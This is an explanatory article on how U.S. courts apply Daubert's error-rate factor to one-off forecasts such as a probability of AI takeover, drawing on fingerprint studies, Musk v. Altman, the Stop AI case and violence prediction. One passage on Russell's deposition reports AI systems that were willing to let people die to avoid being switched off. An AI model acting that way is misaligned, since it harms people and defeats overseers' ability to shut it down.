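# Known or potential error rate as a test for one-off forecasts about AI

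## What does the "known or potential rate of error" ask of an expert?

The "known or potential rate of error" is one factor that U.S. federal judges consider when deciding whether a jury may hear an expert witness. The phrase comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), and lawyers count it among the "Daubert factors". A method's rate of error is the share of its answers that are wrong. A laboratory can measure this for a fingerprint comparison or a blood test by running the method on many cases with known answers and counting the mistakes.

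The error-rate factor is a poor fit for forecasts about artificial intelligence. One such forecast is that there is a 10% chance of AI takeover by 2100, where "AI takeover" means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. This is a one-off forecast, meaning that it gives a probability for an event that has not happened before and that nobody can repeat under similar conditions. There are no past takeovers on which to test the forecaster's method, and the one trial that would count does not end until 2100. The problem came up in federal court in 2026, in Musk v. Altman, over the testimony of the computer scientist Stuart Russell. What a judge can fairly demand of such a witness depends on what the error-rate factor requires, and the Supreme Court left much of that open.

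### The judge as gatekeeper

The Daubert case began when the parents of two children with serious birth defects sued Merrell Dow, blaming Bendectin, a drug the mothers had taken while pregnant. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients and concluded that nobody had shown the drug to be a risk factor. The families answered with eight experts, who relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and new analyses of old data. The lower courts rejected that evidence. The appeals court relied on Frye v. United States, a 1923 case that required a scientific technique to have "general acceptance" in its field.

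The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the Frye test. It also gave trial judges a wider duty, known as gatekeeping, to make sure that scientific testimony is both relevant and reliable before the jury hears it. Justice Blackmun, writing for the Court, read "knowledge" in the rule on experts to mean "more than subjective belief or unsupported speculation".

That rule is now the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), whose current wording took effect on December 1, 2023. The side that offers an expert must show the judge that four things are "more likely than not" true: the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, reliable principles and methods produced it, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The drafting committee explained that many judges had been leaving doubts about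 an expert's basis to the jury, although the rule required judges to settle those doubts first. It also reworded the fourth requirement to keep experts from claiming more than their method can support. An expert who can defend the claim that AI systems might come to resist human control may still have trouble defending a 10% probability that they will.

The standard concerns reliability, which the committee stresses is a lower bar than correctness. If an expert put the chance of takeover at 10%, the lawyers would have to show that the expert's method is reliable for producing estimates like that, but not that 10% is correct.

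In Daubert the Court suggested five considerations for judging that:

- Testing: the judge considers whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has.
- Peer review: the judge considers whether other scientists have scrutinised the work, with publication relevant but not decisive.
- Error: the judge considers the technique's known or potential rate of error.
- Standards: the judge considers whether practitioners have, and keep to, standards that control how they carry out the technique.
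- Acceptance: the judge may still consider whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

The Court disclaimed any "definitive checklist or test" and called the inquiry "a flexible one". The committee's 2000 note on the rule likewise describes the factors as neither exclusive nor dispositive, and cites a 1996 appeals decision that they do not fit a sociologist's testimony neatly. An expert without an error rate is therefore not automatically excluded. But since Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), gatekeeping has covered every kind of expert, and the committee rejects gentler treatment for those outside the sciences. Judges must find all expert testimony "properly grounded, well-reasoned, and not speculative", and the committee adds that the more subjective and controversial an inquiry is, the more likely a judge should be to exclude it. A forecaster therefore gains little by arguing that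 error rates do not apply to forecasts.

### The voice-identification case behind the phrase

Blackmun discussed error in only one sentence, where he wrote that a judge assessing a scientific technique should normally take into account its "known or potential rate of error". He did not define the term, and the closest he came to explaining it was to cite an example, the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Tamara Jo Smith* (1989).

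Tanya and Tamara Smith were identical twins who telephoned banks, posed as bank employees and authorised wire transfers of money that did not exist. One important issue at trial was which twin had made which call. The government's witness, Hirotaka Nakasone, compared spectrograms, which are printed pictures of a voice that plot frequency, time and energy. He thought it highly probable that Tanya had made one of the calls, and probable that Tamara had made another.

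Nakasone also told the jury the technique's error rates. Oscar Tosi of Michigan State University had run 35,000 comparisons between 1968 and 1970. Examiners matched a voice to the wrong person (a false identification) in 2.4% of cases and ruled out the right person (a false elimination) in about 6%. A 1987 FBI report gave 0.31% and 0.53% for the same two rates. On cross-examination, Nakasone acknowledged two other studies with error rates of 62.7% and 83.33%, which he attributed to undertrained examiners, too few samples and unrealistic conditions. The appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to let him testify, observing that a technique need not be infallible to be reliable.

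This is an odd model for a "known" rate, because measured error for the same technique ran from under 1% to over 80%, depending on who did the testing and how, and the judges left the jury to weigh the conflicting figures. They were also applying the old Frye test, four years before Daubert. They took the phrase "potential rate of error" from United States v. Williams, a 1978 decision in which another appeals court listed it among several signs that a technique is reliable.

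Nakasone testified that he had done spectrographic analysis 150 times and that nobody had ever informed him of a misidentification. In real casework the truth often never comes out, so he may have made no errors, or he may have made errors that nobody found. A forecaster whose predictions no one has yet refuted is in the same position.

He also conceded that no study had tested black women, and both defendants were black women. The trouble here is the reference class, the set of past cases with which someone compares a new case in order to read off a frequency. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. Tosi's 2.4% is a base rate of false identifications among the speakers he recorded. Whether it carried over to these two women depended on whether they belonged with his speakers, and no one had the data to say. (Nakasone did testify that the twins' voices differed consistently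 from each other, which helped somewhat.)

### Counting errors against an answer key

A fingerprint study shows what it takes to measure an error rate properly. Examiners compare a latent print, a mark left by a finger on a surface, with an exemplar, a print recorded from a known person. American courts had relied on such comparisons for about a century before anyone measured their accuracy on a large scale. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) measured it for the FBI and Noblis, a research organisation, in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*. They recruited 169 examiners and gave each about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs. They chose prints that covered the range of quality examiners meet in casework, and made the pairs comparable to those found by searching a database of over 58 million people. Only the researchers knew the right answer for each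 pair.

An examiner could make a false positive, declaring that two prints came from the same finger when they did not, or a false negative, declaring that they came from different fingers when they came from the same one. According to a news report, *False positives rare from fingerprint examiners* (2011), the examiners made six false positives in all, a rate of about 0.1%. Their false negative rate was about 7.5%, and 85% of them made at least one false negative.

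Measuring a rare error rate takes thousands of trials. Six errors round to 0.1% only if examiners gave at least 4,000 answers on non-matching pairs. With 100 answers, the researchers would probably have seen no false positives. They would have learned little from that, because a method that errs 3% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes in 100 trials.

Fingerprint examination also has no single error rate, since its false positive rate (0.1%) is so different from its false negative rate (7.5%). Predictions of harm can likewise fail in two ways: a false alarm predicts a harm that does not happen, and a missed warning fails to predict one that does. In a criminal trial, the false positive is the more serious error because it can send an innocent person to prison. For a catastrophe, the missed warning might well be far worse, so a judge who considered only false alarms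 could overlook the more serious error.

A field of expertise as such doesn't have an error rate either. Ulery and colleagues found that a second examiner independently judging the same pair would have caught every false positive and most of the false negatives. The 0.1% rate is for one examiner working alone, and a laboratory that always checks twice should do better.

In a 2016 report on forensic science, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists that advised the White House, argued that only studies of this design, called "black-box" studies, can establish that a method resting on human judgement is valid. In such a study researchers score the examiners' answers without regard to how the examiners reached them. PCAST wanted the studies to use many examiners and realistic samples, and to keep the answers from the examiners and anyone they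 dealt with. It also wanted researchers to fix their analysis in advance and have no stake in the result, and more than one group to reach similar findings. Experts were then to report the upper end of the plausible range for the error rate as well as the best estimate. PCAST judged fingerprint analysis valid, though it calculated that false positives could be as frequent as one in 306 on the FBI study's data and one in 18 on another laboratory's.

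Eric Lander, who co-chaired the PCAST project, tried to get standards like these into the evidence rules. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, recalls in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that Lander asked for an official note on forensic reliability, and that Capra had to explain that notes can only accompany an amendment. When the committee amended the rule in 2023, it wrote in the note that a judge deciding on forensic testimony should "(where possible)" receive an estimate of the method's known or potential rate of error, drawing where appropriate on studies of how often the method gives accurate results.

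All of PCAST's conditions depend on known correct answers. Someone has to know which pairs match before anyone can score the examiners. No one knows whether AI will take over by 2100, and even a carefully designed study can't supply that answer.

### What "potential" might mean

Because the Court wrote "known *or* potential", an expert without a measured error rate may still be able to address this factor. The Court did not explain "potential", which can be read in several ways.

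A judge could take the potential rate to mean the error rate a test would find if someone ran it. This reading fits the rest of the opinion, where Blackmun's key question is whether a technique "can be (and has been) tested". A new blood test would qualify before anyone had measured its errors, because a laboratory could soon measure them. A forecast of an AI takeover would do badly, because testing it directly means waiting to see whether the takeover happens.

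Alternatively, the potential rate could be an estimate of how often the method is likely to fail in the case at hand, based on its known sources of error. The older cases tend to support this reading. The judges in Smith listed "the potential rate of error" and then discussed measured rates as evidence of how far to trust the technique before them. Nakasone reasoned similarly when he said that poor recordings and disguised voices would increase false eliminations in particular. This reading seems the most natural and the most useful to a forecaster, who can at least examine each step of the reasoning and say how often steps of that kind go wrong.

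The weakest reading of the factor, under which an expert need only admit that the method can err, seems too weak. Every method can err, so any expert could satisfy the factor, and the committee asked in 2023 for an "estimate" of the error rate.

The Court also did not say which errors a judge should count. *Judicial Control of the Rate of Error in Expert Witness Testimony*, a post on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, criticizes litigants for passing off confidence intervals and p-values as the rate of error. These statistics measure how far chance in the choice of sample could have shaped a result. They do not account for a biased sample or a wrong model, so a study can have a narrow interval and still be badly mistaken. Because the Court used technical terms so loosely, the blog's author finds it hard to tell whether the justices meant random error.

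The Court did not say how high an error rate is too high. It did not need to, because it sent the case back to the appeals court without applying its factors to the Bendectin experts. Chief Justice Rehnquist, joined by Justice Stevens, objected that observations not applied to particular testimony tend to be "not only general, but vague and abstract", and he doubted that federal judges should have to become "amateur scientists".

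*The Hidden Daubert Factor* (Meixner and Seidman Diamond, 2014) studies how judges respond to Daubert challenges in their opinions. The hidden factor is what the paper calls implicit error rate analysis, in which a judge looks for places where a method could go wrong without treating this as a question about a numerical rate. Such analysis predicted whether the judge admitted the evidence, and it varied across expert disciplines. Meixner and Seidman Diamond conclude that judges make a real effort to assess methods for themselves, rather than relying only on outward signs such as peer review and general acceptance.

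This finding calls for some caution, because judges write the opinions that defend their own rulings. A judge who has already decided to exclude a witness has reason to dwell on the method's faults, so the link between analysis and outcome does not show which came first. But if the finding is even roughly right, a judge would rarely exclude a forecaster of AI takeover only for lacking a numerical error rate. The judge would be more likely to examine the argument for a step that could fail.

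### When the answer is itself a probability

A fingerprint examiner who declares a match is either right or wrong, but no outcome would prove a forecaster right or wrong for giving AI takeover a 10% chance by 2100. If no takeover happens, the forecaster already considered that more likely, and if one does, events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Neither the voice case nor the fingerprint study raises this further mismatch.

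One can check a forecaster's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. Suppose such a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and about ten occur. An official who treated every forecast as a warning would have raised about 90 false alarms, and one who ignored them all would have missed about ten disasters, even though the forecaster made no mistake. False alarms and missed warnings come from a rule for acting on probabilities, such as evacuating above 5%, so an expert who only states the probability has no such errors to count until somebody supplies the rule.

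This also answers an objection that a lawyer might base on Blackmun's remark that "[c]onjectures that are probably wrong are of little use" in reaching a binding judgment. A forecaster who gives takeover a 10% chance agrees that it probably won't happen, so the forecast is not a conjecture that it will. The dispute is over whether the figure should be 10%, 1% or 40%.

Calibration again requires many cases, which raises the problem of choosing a reference class. Someone who compares advanced AI with earlier technologies will get a base rate of zero, because none of them ever took lasting control of humanity's future. Someone who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species among less capable ones will get a much higher rate. Both comparisons are reasonable. Ulery and colleagues could settle the matter for fingerprints by choosing 744 pairs to resemble those that examiners see at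 work. There is no such casework for AI takeover, so the forecaster has to argue for the comparison, and most of the disagreement over the 10% is likely to be about that argument.

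## What happened when a court was asked to admit a probability of AI catastrophe?

In 2026, in Musk v. Altman, a federal judge in Oakland, California, refused to let an expert witness tell a jury how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, admitted three of the four opinions offered by the expert, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. She excluded the one about catastrophe, mainly because it relied on other people's probabilities. She did not mention an error rate in her written ruling, although one might expect a judge to ask for one after Daubert.

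Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, claiming that Sam Altman, its chief executive, and others had broken their commitments by turning it into a business with Microsoft's help. Both Musk and Altman said they had wanted OpenAI to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at almost every task) safely and for everyone's benefit. Musk's lawyers therefore wanted an expert on the dangers, and they paid Russell $5,000 an hour, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

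### Russell's opinions and OpenAI's objections

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers quoted Russell's own summary of his four opinions. In substance they were:

- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- Without investment and a better understanding of how AI works and how to control it, the technology poses substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction.
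- AI companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the safety risks.
- If nobody adequately addresses the risks of AI, they "could become potentially catastrophic".

The catastrophe opinion contains no number, and as worded it is hard to dispute, since "could" and "potentially" commit Russell to very little. The numbers came in as support. Russell cited probabilities of human extinction from AI that other people had given. (Extinction is a narrower outcome than AI takeover, because people might lose control for good and still survive.)

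OpenAI asked the judge to exclude all of Russell's testimony. Its lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. They argued that his evidence was irrelevant because he had no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices, and that his opinion on incentives rested on his "say-so" and an anonymous news article. They also called his catastrophe opinion "speculative and unreliable" because its probabilities came from unsourced hearsay that he had not analysed himself.

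The Midas Project, a civil society group that had already clashed with OpenAI, accused the company of hypocrisy. Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman's signature is awkward for OpenAI, but it does not answer the objection about the numbers, because people can agree that a risk deserves attention without agreeing that anyone knows how large it is.

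### The deposition of December 2, 2025

By then Russell had already faced the question of reliability in a deposition (questioning under oath before trial). In an exchange quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, a lawyer asked him whether there was any "scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on AGI extinction risk". Russell called that the right question but did not offer a way. He said he could not tell where the widely quoted estimates came from. One example was the economist Daron Acemoglu's figure of 25%, which as far as Russell knew was Acemoglu's best guess given everything he understood about the technology and its regulation.

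When the lawyer asked again, Russell said it was "very difficult partly because we don't understand how these systems work". He also cited qualitative evidence, such as AI systems that were willing to let people die to avoid being switched off. PC Gamer's writer suggests Russell may have been thinking of experiments like those by the AI company Anthropic, which placed its models in simulated dilemmas.

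For a lawyer who wants to show that the percentages are unreliable, this is close to a concession. But Russell's main argument compared the risk with a limit. He thought people would accept a risk of extinction from AI of around 1 in 100 million per year, comparable to background risks such as asteroids. Well-known researchers and the heads of several AI companies had given estimates in the same range as Acemoglu's, and Russell saw nothing in their statements to suggest that the risk was anywhere near that low.

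This argument can hold even when the risk estimate is far too high. Suppose someone estimates the risk at 1% a year, and that figure is 10,000 times too high. The true risk would be one in a million a year, still 100 times Russell's limit. So Russell did not need to know whether the right number was 5% or 25%.

Russell did need some reason to think the estimates were not wrong by a factor of a million, and it is not clear that he had one. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers he named, has said that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Hinton's own guess is 10 to 20%. The other estimates Axios collected range from 99.99%, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to the view of Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, that catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Guesses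 that far apart can't all be close to the truth, and anyone who already thinks the high ones are baseless will not find a margin of 10,000 reassuring. A lawyer could separately dispute Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million, because it is a claim about what people would accept.

### Whose probability was it?

Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on the motion on March 13, 2026. According to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, she said she would probably allow Russell's testimony. OpenAI's lawyer then asked her to at least exclude his view that AGI could threaten humanity's existence. The lawyer said Russell had determined the risk to be 1 to 3% a year over ten years, that he had no scientific basis for this, and that jurors might start worrying about themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers gave a different account. They put forward no figure of their own, and said they had cited industry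 leaders' estimates only to support Russell's view that there was a risk.

The arithmetic fits Musk's side somewhat better. A risk of 1% a year compounds to about 10% over ten years, and 3% a year to about 26%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25%, and Musk has put it at around 20%. The yearly figures look like the leaders' estimates spread over a decade, though this doesn't prove that anyone produced them that way.

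If the judge took the probabilities to be Russell's own, Russell had to defend a method for reaching them, and he had testified that he couldn't say where the widely quoted ones came from. If they were other people's, nobody in the courtroom could defend them.

### The order of March 25, 2026

Musk's lawyers presented the probabilities as other people's, and the judge's written order depended on that choice. She first addressed the rest of Russell's testimony, finding him qualified to discuss AI's power, its risks and the incentives behind it because he had studied the field for nearly fifty years and published extensively. She admitted his opinions on AI's power and risks, which she found directly related to Musk's theory of the case.

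She also admitted the opinion on incentives, over the "say-so" objection, because of Russell's experience in the field and the evidence he cited of massive private investment in AI. She relied on an earlier appeals court decision that had accepted forty years of work in an industry as a sufficient basis for expert testimony.

She excluded the catastrophe opinion on two grounds. The first was hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers as true. Musk had confirmed at the March hearing that Russell "does not adopt these probabilities as his own opinion", and under Ninth Circuit precedent an expert cannot be a mere "conduit or transmitter" for what others have said. Experts often use other people's findings, but they are supposed to apply their own expertise to them. If Russell had simply repeated a figure of 25%, OpenAI's lawyers could not have cross-examined the person who came up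 with it.

Gonzalez Rogers's other ground was Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. She found that it did "to the extent" that the opinion relied on "unsupported assertions of such probabilities". She then granted OpenAI's motion and excluded the whole opinion.

In the passage on Russell, the judge made no finding on error rate and did not work through the other Daubert factors. She also did not say that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. The words "speculative and unreliable" appear in the order as OpenAI's argument. Her own word, "unsupported", suggests she wanted some basis for a number, but she did not say what kind. She could hardly have required error rates in general, because she admitted opinions on the incentives of companies and governments, and nobody has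 measured how often computer scientists are right about those.

### From the numbers to the subject

The judge's reasons for the order were about probabilities, but the opinion she excluded did not state one. On April 30, before Russell was due to testify, the lawyers argued over what the order covered. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo, who had prepared a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event, argued that the judge had barred only numerical estimates, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Gonzalez Rogers disagreed and said that Russell could not discuss anything about a catastrophic or extinction event.

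Her reason this time was relevance. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), a longer account of the exchange, quotes her as saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." The case was about a breach of charitable trust, and she did not want it sidetracked. When Molo protested that jurors should hear about scientifically accepted risks, she replied that Russell could "testify to the risks I've found credible".

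That remark was a quick reply during an argument, though it sounds like a judgement on the evidence for extinction. She had made no such finding in her written order. In the same exchange she said "There are risks, sure", and that a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI had damaged humanity. She seems more likely to have thought the subject did not belong in this case. If so, a better number would not have helped Russell, because by April 30 she was excluding the whole topic.

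The jury heard about extinction anyway, from Musk. He testified that he had seen AI as a "double-edged sword" that might cure every disease or "kill everyone", and that this was why he had started OpenAI. A witness can describe his own fear to explain his actions, whether or not the fear was well founded. But an expert's description of a danger is offered as evidence that the danger exists, so only Russell's version had to pass the test for reliability.

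Russell testified on Monday, May 4. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) describes him as Musk's only expert witness on AI technology and says his testimony did not answer the central legal question. He told the jury about racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users whose emotional attachments had led to psychosis. He also said the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage. According to ABC News, he described the "winner take all" struggle over AI as a threat to humanity in itself, which comes close to the barred subject but does not state a probability.

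None of this affected the result. On May 18 the nine-member advisory jury found unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jurors had concluded that any harm to Musk came before cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022 (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026), so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal. The appeals court could settle the question of timing without considering Russell.

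### The damages expert's 50 to 75%

Gonzalez Rogers treated another one-off judgement more leniently in the same order. C. Paul Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, estimated that 50 to 75% of OpenAI's value was attributable to Musk's contributions. The estimate supported a claim for as much as $134 billion. OpenAI and Microsoft asked her to exclude the estimate under Daubert, and she refused.

Nobody can measure the error rate of this estimate, because no one can rerun OpenAI's history without Musk to see what the company would have been worth. In one way the estimate is harder to check than a forecast of AI takeover. People should know by 2100 whether a takeover has happened, but no future event will show how much of the credit belongs to Musk.

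The judge said at the March hearing that Musk's claim rested on "numbers out of the air", according to the headline of the Financial Times' *Musk's $134bn claim against OpenAI rests on 'numbers out of the air'* (2026). Local News Matters reported that she pressed Musk's lawyers on how the expert could value a start-up in this industry, and seemed persuaded once she heard that he was also a venture capitalist who had funded a number of companies over ten years.

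In the written order she explained what had satisfied her. Wazzan had drawn his range from four things:

- Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before he left in 2018
- the ownership stake proposed for Musk in a draft table of shareholders that the founders drew up in 2017
- Musk's current stake in his own AI company, xAI
- Musk's contributions other than money.

Wazzan's report explained why each factor mattered and how the factors together led to his range, with support from the financial literature and his own experience. OpenAI and Microsoft objected that he had used no accepted methodology. Gonzalez Rogers answered that start-ups are unusual to value and the facts of the case were fairly novel, and she cited an appeals court's statement that experts in uncertain fields regularly generate novel hypotheses. The companies also accused him of picking convenient factors, which she treated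 as a question of how much weight the jury should give his testimony. She wrote that she had to decide whether his methodology was unreliable or lacked sufficient facts and data, not whether she agreed with him.

This looks much like the implicit error rate analysis that Meixner and Seidman Diamond found in judges' opinions, and it is fairly lenient. An expert can explain every step of a method that gives wrong answers, and Wazzan had no record of past attributions that anyone had checked. The appeals decisions that Gonzalez Rogers cited on convenient factors date from 2013 and 2022. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 later pressed judges to settle such doubts themselves, and a stricter judge might have done so.

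Still, unlike Russell, Wazzan put forward the number as his own and showed how he had reached it, so OpenAI's lawyers could attack each step. A forecaster could do something similar by breaking the risk of AI takeover into stages, giving a personal estimate for each and explaining the evidence for it.

Such a forecaster might not have succeeded in Musk v. Altman. If the jurors had found for Musk, they would have needed a figure for damages, but they could decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises without a probability of extinction. A probability of extinction might also make jurors afraid for their families, which a percentage of a company's value is unlikely to do.

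### What the rulings leave open

Gonzalez Rogers's order governed one trial and does not bind other federal judges. Her rule against using an expert as a conduit is the part of her reasoning most likely to apply elsewhere, because people who write about AI catastrophe often rely on lists of other people's estimates. Under her order, an expert who recites such a list without endorsing any of the figures can expect to have that testimony excluded. She did not say whether she would admit testimony from an expert who had surveyed researchers and analysed their answers, or who gave a probability and defended it. She also did not decide whether such an expert would need an error rate.

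Her ruling on prejudice depends even more on the case. Rule 403 requires a judge to weigh the danger of prejudice against the value of the evidence, and a probability of catastrophe had little value in a dispute over a charity. When people ask a court to stop a project because it might destroy the world, as some have done with particle colliders, the court mostly has to decide how likely that is. The number might frighten jurors just as much in such a case, but a judge would have a far stronger reason to admit it.

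### The Stop AI prosecution

A criminal case in San Francisco came closer to making the size of the risk a disputed question in court. Members of the activist group Stop AI believe AI development will probably lead to human extinction, and the group wants a permanent international ban on it. On February 22, 2025, protesters from the group chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but they refused, according to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. Prosecutors charged one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, with four misdemeanours, including trespassing and unlawful assembly.

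Kaufmyn said her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would argue necessity, a defence that excuses illegal conduct if the defendant acted to prevent a more serious harm. Mishaan had subpoenaed Altman, and Kaufmyn hoped his testimony would support that defence, but the court quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). When the trial began, Kaufmyn did not know whether the judge would allow the defence.

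Russell testified as an expert witness. Kaufmyn said afterwards that, given his testimony, she was surprised the jury found her guilty on all four counts, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. So the judge, Michael Begert, admitted at least some expert evidence about AI. Neither Gazetteer SF nor the SF District Attorney reported whether Russell spoke about extinction or gave a probability, or whether Begert let the jury consider necessity. Either way, the case would not settle the federal question, because a state court does not apply Rule 702.

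Begert later dismissed the charge of interfering with a business, a dismissal Mishaan attributed to First Amendment issues. He sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven. The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety "as a means to an end".

The jurors may have had a simpler reason. California's necessity defence also requires an emergency and the lack of an adequate legal alternative, and the police had offered the protesters a place on the sidewalk. Someone who believed in a 10% chance of AI takeover by 2100 could still doubt that chaining one company's door would lower that chance.

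## How have courts treated other predictions of events that happen once?

American courts heard experts predict one-off events long before Russell testified, and they have treated those predictions differently. Judges usually let juries hear psychiatrists predict that a convicted murderer would be violent again, despite evidence that most such predictions are wrong. But judges did not examine the science before dismissing lawsuits that warned a physics experiment might destroy the Earth.

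### Psychiatrists who were wrong two times in three

The leading case on predicting violence is Barefoot v. Estelle, which the Supreme Court decided in 1983. A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. To sentence him to death, the jurors had to find a probability that he would commit more violent crimes and remain a threat to society. Two psychiatrists who had not examined him testified for the prosecution that he would. They answered hypothetical questions about a man with his history, and one, James Grigson, put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute".

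The American Psychiatric Association sided with Barefoot, telling the Court that psychiatrists' predictions of long-term violence were wrong about two times in three. The figure came from research that the psychologist John Monahan had reviewed. Clinicians had predicted violence over several years among institutionalized people who had a diagnosis of mental illness and had already been violent, and no more than one in three of those predictions came true. The figure is therefore the share of predictions of violence that proved false. It does not count the violent people whom clinicians failed to identify, and it may not apply to a man like Barefoot, whose alternative to execution was a life sentence.

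The Court allowed the testimony anyway. Justice White wrote that barring psychiatrists from the subject would be like asking the Court to "disinvent the wheel". Texas already let jurors predict dangerousness, and he saw no sense in letting laypeople do it while keeping doctors out. He thought cross-examination and opposing experts could expose a bad prediction, and he added that nobody had claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, only most of the time. Justice Blackmun, who ten years later wrote the sentence in Daubert about the rate of error, dissented because he thought jurors would give a doctor's word more weight than it deserved.

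White had a point, because a method can be wrong two times in three and still be informative. Suppose one in ten of the people in those studies went on to be violent. A clinician who could identify a group in which one in three did so would give the jury useful information, provided the clinician said "one in three". Grigson said 100%, which was far more than the research could support, and the Court's ruling did not require him to adjust his figure to match it.

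Barefoot settled whether the Constitution allows the testimony, but not whether the rules of evidence do. Judge Emilio Garza of the Fifth Circuit addressed the second question in a special concurrence in Flores v. Johnson (2000), where another psychiatrist had called a defendant dangerous without examining him. Garza concluded that such testimony failed all five Daubert factors, including the error rate. He still agreed to leave the death sentence in place because Barefoot remained the law.

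Texas's highest criminal court went further in Coble v. State (2010). The psychiatrist Richard Coons had predicted violence using his own list of factors, including the defendant's history, attitude to violence and conscience. He could not point to any book or study that used the same list, and he had never checked whether his earlier predictions came true. The defendant, Billie Wayne Coble, had by then spent eighteen years on death row without a disciplinary report. The court held that the trial judge should have excluded Coons's testimony, but it upheld the death sentence because it found the error harmless.

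Coons could have estimated his error rate by comparing his earlier predictions with prison records of violence. The court faulted him partly for not doing so, which is fairer than faulting a forecaster for omitting a check that nobody could do.

### An error rate from a scoring sheet

Actuarial instruments are based on the kind of counting that Coons neglected. Each is a scoring sheet that turns facts about a person into a score, then gives the share of people with similar scores who became violent. One of the best known, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, has twelve items, including a psychopathy score, age at the time of the offence and trouble at primary school. Its developers built it from the records of 618 men from a secure psychiatric hospital in Ontario, and divided the men by score into nine categories.

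Over about seven years, 31% of the men committed another violent offence. None of the 11 men in the lowest category did, compared with 35% of the 116 men in the middle one and all nine men in the highest.

These counts give error rates once someone picks a cut-off. If an expert predicts violence for everyone in the top three categories, about 36% of the predictions are false alarms, and the expert misses about 62% of the men who went on to be violent. With only the top two categories, false alarms fall to about 18%, but the expert misses about 84% of the violent men. Choosing the cut-off means deciding which error matters more. The rates are also somewhat optimistic, because they come from the men on whom the instrument was built, and scoring sheets usually do worse on new people.

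### From the group to the person

It isn't obvious what a court can learn about the one man it is sentencing from a rate for 116 others. In the British Journal of Psychiatry in 2007, Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke compared the usual margin of error for a group with a margin for an individual. For the group in the 35% category, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 44%. They then put a group size of one into the same kind of formula, which gives a range of roughly 3% to 91% for a man in that category. They concluded that such margins made the results virtually meaningless for individuals.

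Critics, including Karl Hanson and Philip Howard in 2010, replied that the individual interval does not measure how accurate an instrument is. One man either reoffends or does not, so an interval for a sample of one will always cover most of the range. For a fair coin, the same formula with a group size of one puts the chance of heads on the next toss between about 5% and 95%, although the chance is 50%. The critics are right about the formula. If a man does belong in the 35% category, and nobody knows anything else relevant about him, 35% is a sensible figure to give a court.

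The harder problem is whether he belongs in the group. He might be older than the Ontario men, live under closer supervision, or have an illness that isn't on the scoring sheet. The same question arose about the twins in the voice-identification case. A confidence interval cannot answer it, because the interval accounts only for sampling error within the group.

In *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014) propose that judges treat the two steps separately. They call general findings about groups "framework" evidence, and an expert's application of them to the case at hand "diagnostic" evidence. In their example, a woman with breast cancer sues a doctor who did not recommend a mammogram. One expert gives framework evidence by testifying that research puts the best age for screening between forty and fifty. Another, who knows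 the research and has seen hundreds of patients, gives diagnostic evidence by testifying that this woman should have had the test at thirty-five.

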